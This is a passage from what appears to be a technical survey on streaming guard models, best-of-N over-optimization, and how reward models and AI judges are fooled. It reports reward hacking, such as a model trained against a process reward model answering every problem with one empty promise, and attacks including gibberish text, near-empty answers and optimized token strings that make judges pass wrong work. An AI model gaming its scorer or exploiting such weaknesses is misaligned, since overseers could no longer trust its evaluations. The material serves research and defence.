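The first three results come from the same benchmarks, but they do not show which kind of label is best, because the guards also differ in size, base model and training data. HaloGuard's score is probably too high, because Lenin and colleagues designed its corrective training data partly around the first version's errors on these six benchmarks, although they excluded the benchmark responses themselves. They also chose its thresholds on the benchmarks, but that made little difference, since thresholds chosen on one half and tested on the other gave 83.3. HaloGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard comes mostly from two benchmarks. It scores lower on three others, and misses 30% of the harmful responses on one of those.

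*SentGuard* tests its guard on five datasets, four of them public. On average, the guard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe responses at some point. Qwen3Guard's largest streaming model caught about 70% and flagged about 9%. The gap in detection is largest on the dataset built for the paper. On the four public datasets, *SentGuard*'s guard caught about 91% and Qwen3Guard about 78%. Because the measure counts sentences from the start of the response, a guard gets credit for flagging a response before any harm appears, but not for catching harm that begins in the third sentence. The measure also doesn't show how much unsafe text a user would have read.

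### When a correct verdict comes too late

A program cannot take back text that the user has already seen. *PGuard* (2026) makes this point about guards that wait for the end of a response, but it applies to any check that runs after the text is on screen. Two systems with the same guard and verdicts can therefore offer different protection, depending on when they release the text.

Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, examines this release boundary for a much simpler scorer, a fixed list of forbidden text patterns. The generator sends its output in chunks, and the monitor must decide on each chunk before releasing it. If the monitor detects a forbidden pattern only after releasing the chunk that completes it, the detection is correct but too late to block the pattern.

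Missing context affects even exact pattern matching. Suppose the policy forbids any response that contains both "color" and "shape" as whole words. If the text so far ends in "color", the first word matches, but the match disappears if the next chunk begins with "s" and turns the word into "colors". Frost's monitor keeps such provisional matches separate from permanent ones, but it still has to act on the text it has. If "shape" would complete the pattern, the monitor withholds the chunk, even though the next letter might have made the word "shapes". In more than 100,000 test cases, it made the same decisions as a program that rescanned the whole text after each chunk. The monitor checks only the listed patterns, so a paraphrase would get through.

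Learned guards also need several tokens to detect harm. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that the generator has already produced some harmful tokens by the time their guard flags a response. They advise developers to hold back a short buffer of text for the most severe kinds of harm. A rule that requires two bad labels in a row adds to the delay and can never flag a one-token response. HaloGuard therefore stops a response after two consecutive tokens with a risk of at least 0.70 or one token with a risk of at least 0.975.

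Checking less often gives the guard more context but makes the user wait longer. The table shows this for a response of 160 tokens in 16 sentences, from a generator that writes 40 tokens per second. It assumes the program shows no text until that text has passed a check, and it ignores the guard's computing time. The last column assumes each check has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging safe text.

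| Check after | Number of checks | Wait for the first text | Chance of at least one false flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 160 | 0.025 seconds | 80% |
| Every sentence | 16 | 0.25 seconds | 15% |
| The full response | 1 | 4 seconds | 1% |

In practice, errors on neighboring prefixes tend to occur together, so the real increase is smaller. If the errors were independent, requiring two flags in a row would reduce the 80% to about 1.6%. A guard can also combine evidence across tokens. In *PGuard*, versions that model how risk develops from one position to the next detected unsafe responses better than a version that classifies each position separately.

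Checking each sentence need not slow the response much. In simulations with *SentGuard*, each check took 36 milliseconds, so pausing the generator for 16 checks added 576 milliseconds. When the generator wrote the next sentence during each check, the total added delay was only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. The remaining risk is harm that becomes clear only when two sentences are read together, because the first may already be on screen.

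The only way to avoid this is to hold back all the text until the full response has been checked. On standard benchmarks, Qwen3Guard's streaming models score only about two points of F1 below its full-response models. But Lenin and colleagues observe that nearly every harmful response in typical collections is harmful from the first token, so these benchmarks barely test detection of harm that emerges late. Detection is harder in longer, less orderly text. On 569 responses that included the generator's reasoning, Qwen3Guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only about 67% of cases.

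## How does searching for high scores expose a scorer's errors?

A guided system can return bad text even if its scorer is usually right and nobody is attacking it. Each extra candidate gives the scorer another chance to make a mistake, and choosing the highest score favors candidates the scorer has overrated. The resulting loss of quality is usually called over-optimization, or reward hacking.

### Rare mistakes and many candidates

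Suppose every candidate response to a prompt is bad and the scorer wrongly passes each one with probability p. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of N candidates passes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 1%, that chance is 10% for 10 candidates, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. At p = 0.1%, it reaches 63% at 1,000 candidates.

When a task is too hard for the generator, a program that keeps sampling until something passes the scorer will eventually return a wrong answer. A few correct candidates only partly solve this problem. Suppose 1% of the generator's attempts are correct, and the scorer passes all of these and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 correct and 99 wrong ones pass, so the first answer to pass is wrong about half the time.

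In practice, a scorer's mistakes tend to cluster on particular prompts. If a scorer passes half of the bad responses to 2% of prompts and none of the bad responses to the others, its average false-pass rate is still 1%. But with 100 candidates, a bad response passes on only 2% of prompts, compared with 63% if the errors were spread evenly. This clustering offers little protection against an attacker who controls the prompt, because the attacker can search for one of the 2%.

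### The largest of many random errors

For best-of-N and token-level steering, the size of an error matters as well as its frequency. Treat each score as the response's true quality plus an error. If K errors each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the largest of them is on average at most:

σ√(2 log K)

Here log is the natural logarithm. The proof takes five steps:

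1. For any positive number t, exp(t × largest error) is one of the K values exp(t × error), so it is at most their sum.
2. For a normal error, exp(t × error) has an average of exp(t²σ²/2), so the sum has an average of K × exp(t²σ²/2).
3. The exponential function curves upward, so exp(t × average largest error) is at most the average of exp(t × largest error), and therefore at most K × exp(t²σ²/2).
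4. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average largest error is at most (log K)/t + tσ²/2.
5. This expression is smallest at t = √(2 log K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log K).

The table compares this bound with the actual average for independent normal errors and with a weaker bound, σ√K, which assumes only that the average squared error is σ².

| Number of errors K | Actual average of the largest, if independent and normal | Bound for normal errors | Bound for any shape |
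|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77σ | 2.35σ | 4σ |
| 256 | 2.83σ | 3.33σ | 16σ |

If the scorer's errors are normally distributed, squaring the number of candidates raises the bound by only about 40%. The errors don't have to be independent, but they must average zero. If the scorer overrates every long answer, for example, that bias must be added to the bound.

For the normal bound to hold, large errors must also be as rare as they are in a normal distribution. Suppose a scorer is exactly right on 99.9% of responses and 10 points too generous on the rest. Its errors have a standard deviation of 0.32, so the normal bound on the average largest error among 256 candidates is about 1.05. But there is a 23% chance that the 256 include an overrated response, so the actual average is about 2.3.

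Finally, the bound assumes that candidates come from the distribution on which σ was measured and are chosen without regard to the scorer's errors. An attacker violates this assumption by submitting an input because the scorer misjudges it. A σ estimated from ordinary text doesn't limit the error on such an input, so even a single candidate's error can exceed the bound. Averaging several scorers doesn't solve this problem, because it reduces only the errors they don't share.

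An attacker can also use the scores to improve an input step by step. If the roughly 12,000 candidates in the word-swap attack by Tamber and colleagues had been random draws with normally distributed scoring errors, the largest error would have averaged at most 4.3 standard deviations. But each round of the attack started from the best text so far, so small errors in the text's favor could add up.

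### When a higher score means worse text

Random errors make the winning score too high, but more searching can still find better responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates how much of a high score is real when quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The real share is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 responses scores 2.5 points above average but is only 1.25 points better than average. The best of 256 scores 4.0 points above average and is 2.0 points better, so the scorer overrates it by more even though it is a better response.

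In the experiments, however, quality rose and then fell. Human ratings of so many responses would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses labeled by the large model. They then selected responses with the small models and graded those responses with the large one.

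They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far selection has moved the distribution of responses away from the generator's own. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N. With d as its square root, the gain in true quality followed the formula:

gain = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For instance, if the gain peaks at N = 19, it is back to zero by about N = 8,000.

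Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to selected text that differs from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. β fell smoothly as reward models got larger, which suggests that larger ones are more robust. The generator's size had little effect on where the peak occurred.

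The experiment understates the problem in one respect, because it leaves out any gap between the large reward model and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may fail for a generator that can deliberately manipulate its scorer, since their models were too weak to do this.

### How a small average error becomes a large loss

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how much best-of-N can lose when only the scorer's average squared error, ε², is known. The average is over responses that the generator normally writes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap between best-of-N and a better way of choosing responses is at most:

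C/N + ε√N

C measures how rarely the generator writes the good responses. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain one of them. The second term grows because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that the scorer badly overrates.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the scorer's root-mean-square error, ε, is 0.05. The scorer could be wrong by a full point on 0.25% of responses and exactly right on all others, because 0.0025 × 1² = 0.05². Best-of-400 then has a 63% chance of drawing at least one of the wrongly scored responses. If these are worthless but score 1, any that are drawn beat every candidate with a lower score.

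Huang and colleagues prove that such cases exist, so no analysis based on the average error alone can rule out this growth. In practice, the damage depends on the scorer. They tested best-of-8,192 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with the small generator Phi-3-Mini. Relative to the unguided generator, accuracy fell by 5.6% with the weakest reward model and rose by 13.1% with the strongest.

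Moderate searching with a good scorer can be very useful. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) tested best-of-64 with a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model. The generator's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, rose from 44.1% with one candidate to 52.5% with 64. This comparison doesn't show where accuracy would peak.

### Choosing how hard to search

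One remedy is to find the N at which quality peaks. Khalaf and colleagues simplify the search by replacing each score with its percentile u among the generator's responses, from 0 to 1. The percentile of the best-of-N winner has density N × u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. Average quality therefore depends increasingly on the quality of the highest-scoring responses.

Suppose a response's true quality equals its percentile in the scorer's ranking up to the 95th percentile, but all responses above that are worthless. The scorer ranks the lowest-scoring 95% of responses perfectly.

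| N | Chance that the winner is in the top 5% | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.07 |

The system works best with four candidates, and with 50 it works much worse than it would with no scorer. Testing the scorer on randomly chosen pairs would hardly reveal this, because few pairs include a response from the top 5%.

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that average quality either moves in one direction as N grows or turns exactly once, which would make the best N easy to find. The theorem holds if quality rises with the score and then falls, as in the table, but they state it too generally, for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose the only good responses are those with scores between the 10th and 60th percentiles or between the 98th and 99.9th. The chance of selecting a good response is then 52% at N = 1, 18%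 at N = 10, 77% at N = 100 and almost zero at N = 10,000. A search that stopped at the first decline would miss the later peak.

HedgeTune, a method for setting the number of candidates N, needs true quality ratings for a sample of responses, either from people or from a stronger model that is too expensive for regular use. The same calibration works for soft best-of-N, which draws one of the N candidates at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ rises the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

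In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the scores misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ gave about 10% higher average quality than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, as Gao and colleagues had done. Tuning N or λ avoided the decline in quality. When a small model's scores consistently conflicted with the larger one's, the best setting was λ = 0, at which the scorer has no effect.

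Soft selection has worked less well on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a modest benefit. With 75 candidates in each of 60 cases, no single selection strength was best on both of the paper's measures under every type of scoring error. Like a filter's threshold, a strength calibrated on ordinary prompts may not work well under attack.

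More training data moves the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adapts the five-step argument above to derive an upper limit on the quality a system can gain from a scorer trained on M comparisons. The limit grows roughly as √(log M). If the gain grew at exactly this rate, raising M from 600 to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%.

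Aouad and colleagues then measured the peak gain for values of M across this range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For a scorer with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M and only 57% for M itself. Based on the theory, they recommend searching harder only as the training data grows, with the limit on KL divergence rising in line with log M. A lower limit leaves part of what the scorer has learned unused, and a higher one risks over-optimization.

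### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues argue that best-of-N has a basic design flaw, because a designer can't use more computation to draw more candidates without also trusting extreme scores more. Even with the best N, the guaranteed upper limit on loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3), where ε is the scorer's error. The best possible method achieves ε, which is much smaller when the scorer is accurate.

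Their alternative separates the two roles. It multiplies the generator's probability for each response by a weight:

weight = (score − λ)/β, or 0 if the score is below λ

The designer chooses β, and a higher value means less trust in the scorer. The program sets λ so that the weights average 1 over a sample of N responses. It then goes through the responses in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and stops when it accepts one. The weight rises linearly with the score rather than exponentially, so a single extreme score has limited influence. Huang and colleagues call the method pessimistic because it allows for the possibility that unusually high scores are wrong.

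Suppose 99% of a generator's responses score 0.5 and the scorer wrongly gives the remaining 1% a score of 1. Best-of-100 returns one of the overrated responses 63% of the time, and the rate approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows. With β = 0.1, the pessimistic method gives them a weight of about 6, so it returns one about 6% of the time. Once the program draws enough candidates for the method to work, drawing more does not change this rate. But if the 1% really were excellent, the method would still return one only about 6% of the time.

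The table shows the results on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini and a limit of 8,192 candidates, as changes in accuracy relative to the unguided generator.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The pessimistic method prevents a large loss with the weakest scorer and makes little difference with the stronger ones. Across this and two other benchmarks, it did better in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favors the pessimistic method, because it uses the best β for each case while best-of-N uses a fixed N. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N might have avoided much of the loss.

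The guarantee is limited in the same way as the scorer's average error. It assumes that ε² describes the scorer's errors on the generator's outputs for a given prompt, and an attacker may choose a prompt for which ε² is large.

A method that draws few candidates can still exploit the scorer's errors. Lin and Zhang generate only a few candidates, but where the generator is uncertain, they use the reward model's gradients to choose a token to insert. They report that this resists reward hacking better than methods that sample heavily. However, gradients point toward whatever raises the score, including the scorer's errors, so the number of candidates is a poor measure of how hard such a method searches.

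### Capping the reward

In token-level steering, a designer can limit the effect of any one score by lowering every reward above a cap to the cap. In the earlier three-token example, one wrong reward raised a bad token's probability to 59%. A cap of 1, the highest correct reward, would have held it to 16%. That is still far above the 1% it would have had with the correct reward, because the cap lowers the wrong reward without identifying it as wrong.

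*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested caps with ARGS, a token-level method that uses a reward model. ARGS computes the usual steering weights for the generator's most likely next tokens, then picks the token with the highest weight instead of sampling one.

The researchers generated answers to 1,000 prompts about helpfulness and harm, with guidance strength (w) from 0.5 to 2. GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with unguided ones. At w = 0.5, the researchers saw no reward hacking, even without a cap. At higher strengths, the reward model gave the guided answers higher scores on average, but GPT-4 preferred the unguided answer more than 60% of the time.

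Caps of 5 and 2 both lowered the average reward and raised the share of wins and ties at these strengths, but only the cap of 2 prevented reward hacking completely. The difference arises because, if rewards lie between 0 and a cap B, the scorer can change the relative weight of two tokens by at most a factor of exp(wB). At a strength of w = 2, this factor is about 22,000 for a cap of 5 but only 55 for a cap of 2. With the lower cap, a token can't overtake the generator's most likely token unless the generator gives it at least 1/55 of that token's probability.

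Some of the decline may instead occur because ARGS scores prefixes with a reward model built for complete responses. Such scores can be unreliable even without much searching. The experiment doesn't separate the two problems, and a cap would limit the damage from both.

The drawback of a cap is that it makes all rewards above it equal. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a generator writes a biased answer with a reward of 1 90% of the time and a neutral answer with a reward of 2 the other 10%. Steering at w = 1 raises the neutral answer to 23%. With a cap of 1, both answers would have the same reward, and the neutral one would stay at 10%. The cap of 2 in the ARGS experiment was similarly strict. In the paper's main test on the same generator and dataset, unguided answers averaged a reward of 2.76, so the cap would give an average complete answer the same reward as an excellent one.

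The effect of a cap on average reward varied with the decoding method. On a dataset of questions from Reddit, a cap raised ARGS's average only slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29. With controlled decoding, which steers by a learned estimate of the final reward, the cap lowered the average from 3.10 to 2.96. The unguided generator averaged 2.95, so the cap removed nearly all the benefit of steering.

A cap can also help best-of-N, but only if good responses reach it. If 20 good candidates and one overrated candidate all score above the cap, a random choice among them returns the overrated one about 5% of the time. If only the overrated candidate scores above the cap, best-of-N always returns it. The cap therefore has to be low enough for good responses to reach it often, but a lower cap discards more of the information in the scores.

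Wang and colleagues propose a smoother limit that adjusts to each prompt. They estimate a threshold from sampled candidates and convert rewards with an S-shaped curve, so that rewards well below the threshold approach 0 and those well above it approach B. The curve preserves differences between rewards near the threshold and shrinks differences at the extremes. On the Reddit questions, this method raised the average reward to 3.40 with ARGS and 3.37 with controlled decoding.

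These averages come from the same reward model that guided the generator, so they could reflect over-optimization. GPT-4's ratings are better evidence. It rated the new method's answers as at least as good as those from ordinary steering in 67% of comparisons. The gains were less consistent when a different reward model graded the answers. In one test the average rose from 3.20 to 3.40, but in another only from −4.58 to −4.52. The method also assumes that the original reward reflects what the user wants, so an overrated response well above the threshold still receives almost the full reward B.

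## Which responses do reward models and model judges overrate?

A search for high-scoring responses tends to return the ones the scorer overrates most. Researchers have found large errors on nonsense strings, answers with almost no content, and fluent but wrong solutions. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) calls such errors systematic because the scorer consistently gives the wrong score to outputs with a certain property. Anyone who finds that property can trigger the error repeatedly.

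A reward model or model judge may overrate a response because the text is so unlike its training data that nothing in training determined the score. It may also rely on surface features, such as confident phrasing, that usually accompany good answers. Or its verdict may depend on an output so narrow that a small change flips it. These causes can overlap, but they need different remedies.

### Nonsense that outscores GPT-5

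*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* searches for nonsense text that reward models score highly. An attacking language model writes a response, and a program turns it into nonsense by replacing its tokens according to a fixed scheme. The reward model scores the nonsense, and reinforcement learning makes the attacking model more likely to write responses whose nonsense versions score well. Earlier reinforcement learning attacks, such as Adv-RM, kept the text readable.

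The researchers attacked two 8-billion-parameter reward models, including the one ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. For each of 100 test prompts, they compared the scores of eight responses with the score of GPT-5's answer.

| Text | Average score, top-ranked model (Llama-based) | Outscores GPT-5 | Average score, second model (Qwen-based) | Outscores GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
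| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, first scheme | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second scheme | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The top-ranked model scores gibberish from the first scheme an average of 16 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the standard training loss, a gap of that size means a predicted chance of about one in ten million that a person would prefer GPT-5's answer.

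Reward models give most gibberish low scores, and the search found exceptions. Before the attacking model had any training, the second scheme's random tokens averaged −18.15 on the top-ranked reward model, and only 1.1% of the responses outscored GPT-5. Reward models therefore don't overrate everything unfamiliar. Training comparisons rarely include nonsense, so a reward model has to extrapolate when scoring it. The result is usually a low score, but nothing in training ensures that it always is, and a benchmark of ordinary answers doesn't test for exceptions.

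The researchers also had the top-ranked model score prefixes of the first scheme's responses. The shortest prefixes had negative scores on average. Even with 1,792 of the 2,048 tokens, the average was only about 7, well below GPT-5's, but it jumped above 30 when the last eighth was added. Token-level steering would therefore probably not have favored these responses for most of their length, whereas best-of-N would have used the full score. However, the attacking model was rewarded only for complete responses. One trained on the scores of prefixes might find text that scores well earlier.

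### Fluent reasoning that is wrong

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether process reward models check the reasoning in a solution or respond to how it is written. It tests two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion. All three score each step of a mathematical solution from 0 to 1.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o edited thousands of solutions or the questions they answered. Some edits kept the meaning, so the score should have stayed the same. Others broke the link between question and solution or added an unjustified assumption, so the score should have dropped sharply. The table shows the average change in score for the two larger models.

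| Edit | Should the score drop? | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the solution wordier | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unjustified assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Both models correctly ignored changes of wording. But pairing a solution with an unrelated question lowered its score by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average, even though the solution no longer answered the question. The paper's text describes Skywork as the more reliable model on this test, which conflicts with the paper's own averages. The size of a drop also depends on the original solution's score, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

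Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. The evidence supports this better for Skywork than for Qwen. Qwen's scores changed sharply when only the numbers in the question changed, which would not happen if it judged fluency alone.

In the second experiment, they used the models' gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They optimized the tokens on eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and tested them on eight others. The small Skywork model's average score rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's rose from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell from 0.29 to 0.25, but with only eight test solutions, these two changes are too small to mean much. The tokens that worked on the small model were mostly connecting words and formatting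 common in mathematical writing, which suggests that this model relied on surface form.

### Scoring by the last step or the weakest step

Best-of-N needs one score per solution, so the designer must combine the step scores. Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score for the Skywork models, because those models estimate the chance of eventual success. For Qwen, which is meant to detect the first error, they used the lowest step score.

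Suppose the three steps of a flawed solution score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3. The solution gets 0.3 under the last-step rule and 0.1 under the minimum rule. If an attacker adds a fourth step that scores 0.95, the last-step score rises to 0.95 but the minimum stays at 0.1. Text added at the end can never raise the minimum, because each step's score depends only on the text up to that point. So when the researchers attacked Qwen, they placed their tokens before the solution, and the tokens had to raise the score of every low-scoring step at once.

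Tiwari and colleagues argue that the minimum rule helped Qwen resist. They are probably right, but the experiment doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because Qwen's training also differs from that of both Skywork models. The larger Skywork model resisted fairly well even with the last-step rule.

The minimum rule instead overrates short responses that claim nothing, because each additional step is another chance of a low score. Suppose the scorer wrongly gives 5% of sound steps a score below 0.5, and that these errors are independent. A correct ten-step solution then falls below 0.5 about 40% of the time, while a single harmless remark does so only 5% of the time.

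The third experiment produced this failure. Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. With Qwen as the scorer, the model reached a perfect score but 0% accuracy within 100 training steps, by answering every problem with one sentence that promised to solve it.

With the small Skywork model as the scorer, the language model instead learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. The average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the scorer was rewarding, the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. On these problems, the average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rephrasing. Wording therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

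Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% of the gain to content. But accuracy hardly improved, so this part doesn't reflect correct answers either. It may come from features that rephrasing doesn't change, such as the number of steps or the methods a solution mentions. The test was also harsh, because a model this small solves very few AIME problems, so the scorer had little correct work to reward.

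### Answers with almost no content

Model judges often have an easier task than reward models, because they are given the correct answer and only have to check whether a response matches it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that judges can fail even at this task. They noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The language model had stopped solving problems, and 94% of its responses consisted of the same short phrase introducing reasoning. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked about 90% of the model's responses correct.

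The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten near-empty responses: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six generic openings, including three in languages other than English. Each response replaced the full answer to questions from five datasets, so the judges should always have rejected it. In work on judges, "correct" is the positive result, so a false positive is a bad answer that the judge accepts, the reverse of what the term means for guard models.

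In the table, the worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one dataset. The last column gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test with ordinary responses.

| Judge | Average false-pass rate | Worst case | Accuracy on ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
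| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Master-RM, 7 billion | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

The general-purpose models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the rates at which they accepted near-empty answers are a poor guide to current judges. The more lasting result is that a model's accuracy on ordinary responses didn't predict how well it resisted these answers. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o were equally accurate on VerifyBench, but Qwen accepted near-empty answers more than four times as often.

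Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined low false-pass rates with good accuracy, but the false-pass rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge solves the problem itself and passes the response because its own solution matches the reference answer, without properly checking the response.

Some of their other results fit this explanation. When they removed the question from the judge's instructions, Qwen2.5-72B could no longer solve the problem, and its false-pass rate on the grade-school problems of GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. But on a set of open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this cannot be the only cause. Asking the judge to reason before answering, and taking the majority of five verdicts, raised the GSM8K rate to 95.5% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 12.8% to 87.6% for the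 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reasoning may give a judge more room to solve an easy problem itself. But on a dataset covering many subjects, the same change cut the larger model's rate from 51.4% to 5.3%.

Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge, Master-RM, to resist these responses. Its training data combined 160,000 graded answers from earlier work with 20,000 new examples. To make the new examples, they had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled it incorrect. None of the ten test responses appeared in the data.

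Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from ordinary training as a judge. Training on the 160,000 graded answers alone cut the rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding the opening sentences cut it to 0.1%. The added sentences mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. They had little effect on accuracy, which was half a point lower on VerifyBench and two points higher on its harder version.

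### A verdict read from one number

A judge that answers yes or no makes its decision from a single number. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, write it as:

F = (w_no − w_yes) · h + b

h is the list of activations in the judge's last layer just before it writes the verdict, and b is a constant. The judge has a list of weights for each word it can write, and w_no and w_yes are the lists for the two verdicts. The judge says no if F is positive and yes if it is negative. What the judge has computed about the response can affect the verdict only by moving h along one direction, w_no − w_yes.

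Li and colleagues searched for short strings that turn F negative. They built the strings from tokens to which the language models under test assigned high probability, so the strings read more naturally than those from gradient-based attacks. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, each string replaced the whole answer. They tested six general-purpose judges on four datasets, and the false-pass rate was above 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations.

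This figure greatly overstates the effect of any one string, because it counts the attack as successful on a question if at least one string in the pool fools the judge. For one judge with 70 billion parameters, the top-ranked string worked on 32.7% of questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. The ten top-ranked strings together reached 61.5%, and all 936 strings in the pool reached 99.85%. Across the judges and datasets, the median rate for a single string was 30.3%.

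Replacing the whole answer is also the most favorable case for the attacker, so Li and colleagues ran a second test in which they added each string to the end of a wrong answer. The table again shows how often at least one string in the pool succeeded, averaged over the four datasets. The second test used fewer questions and, for some judges, fewer strings.

| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
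|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, 8 billion parameters | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 100% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Master-RM, 7 billion | 5.8% | 0% |

Most of these judges accept a response with no answer much more readily than one with an explicit wrong answer. This suggests that when a response contains an answer, they usually compare it with the reference.

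In a further test, Li and colleagues filtered a new pool of strings to exclude any with formatting markers, speaker labels or words such as "answer" and "yes". Omni-Judge's false-pass rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, so its errors came mainly from text that doesn't belong inside an answer. A developer can strip out much of this text before the judge reads the response. The Qwen3 judge's rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. A single everyday word of agreement made it accept between 50% and 87% of the answers, depending on the dataset. A filter can't remove ordinary words without damaging legitimate answers, so this weakness has to be fixed in the judge.

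The evidence that the narrow output itself causes the errors is weaker. In three judges, successful strings moved the activations toward yes, but the average movement was only slightly aligned with the direction that decides the verdict (absolute cosine between 0.08 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect alignment). Li and colleagues also point out that they measured only successful strings, which by definition moved the verdict toward yes.

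Other scorers don't fit well with the explanation that narrow outputs cause these errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews a study in which, in up to 77.9% of cases, simple patterns fooled judges that write out a verdict. The same patterns hardly affected classifiers that return a label directly, although a classifier's output is just as narrow. The strings from *AdvJudge-Zero* also raised the scores of a reward model that grades from 1 to 5. A single-number output probably doesn't create the errors, but it makes them easier to search for, as it does with reward models.

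### Which of these would a generator write?

Gupta and Joshi call a scorer's error exploitable if the language model in training can produce the text that triggers it often enough for the reward to reinforce it. In a controlled experiment they describe, researchers planted errors in a scorer. When the scorer rewarded any answer containing a certain word, the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the error. When the error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

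Guided decoding is less exposed than training because the generator's weights are fixed, so it cannot learn to repeat outputs that the scorer overrates. The gibberish attack and the optimized tokens therefore need an attacker, who would have to submit the text to the scorer directly or get the generator to copy it. An ordinary generator has practically no chance of writing 2,000 tokens of a particular kind of nonsense, so even best-of-N sampling would almost never produce it.

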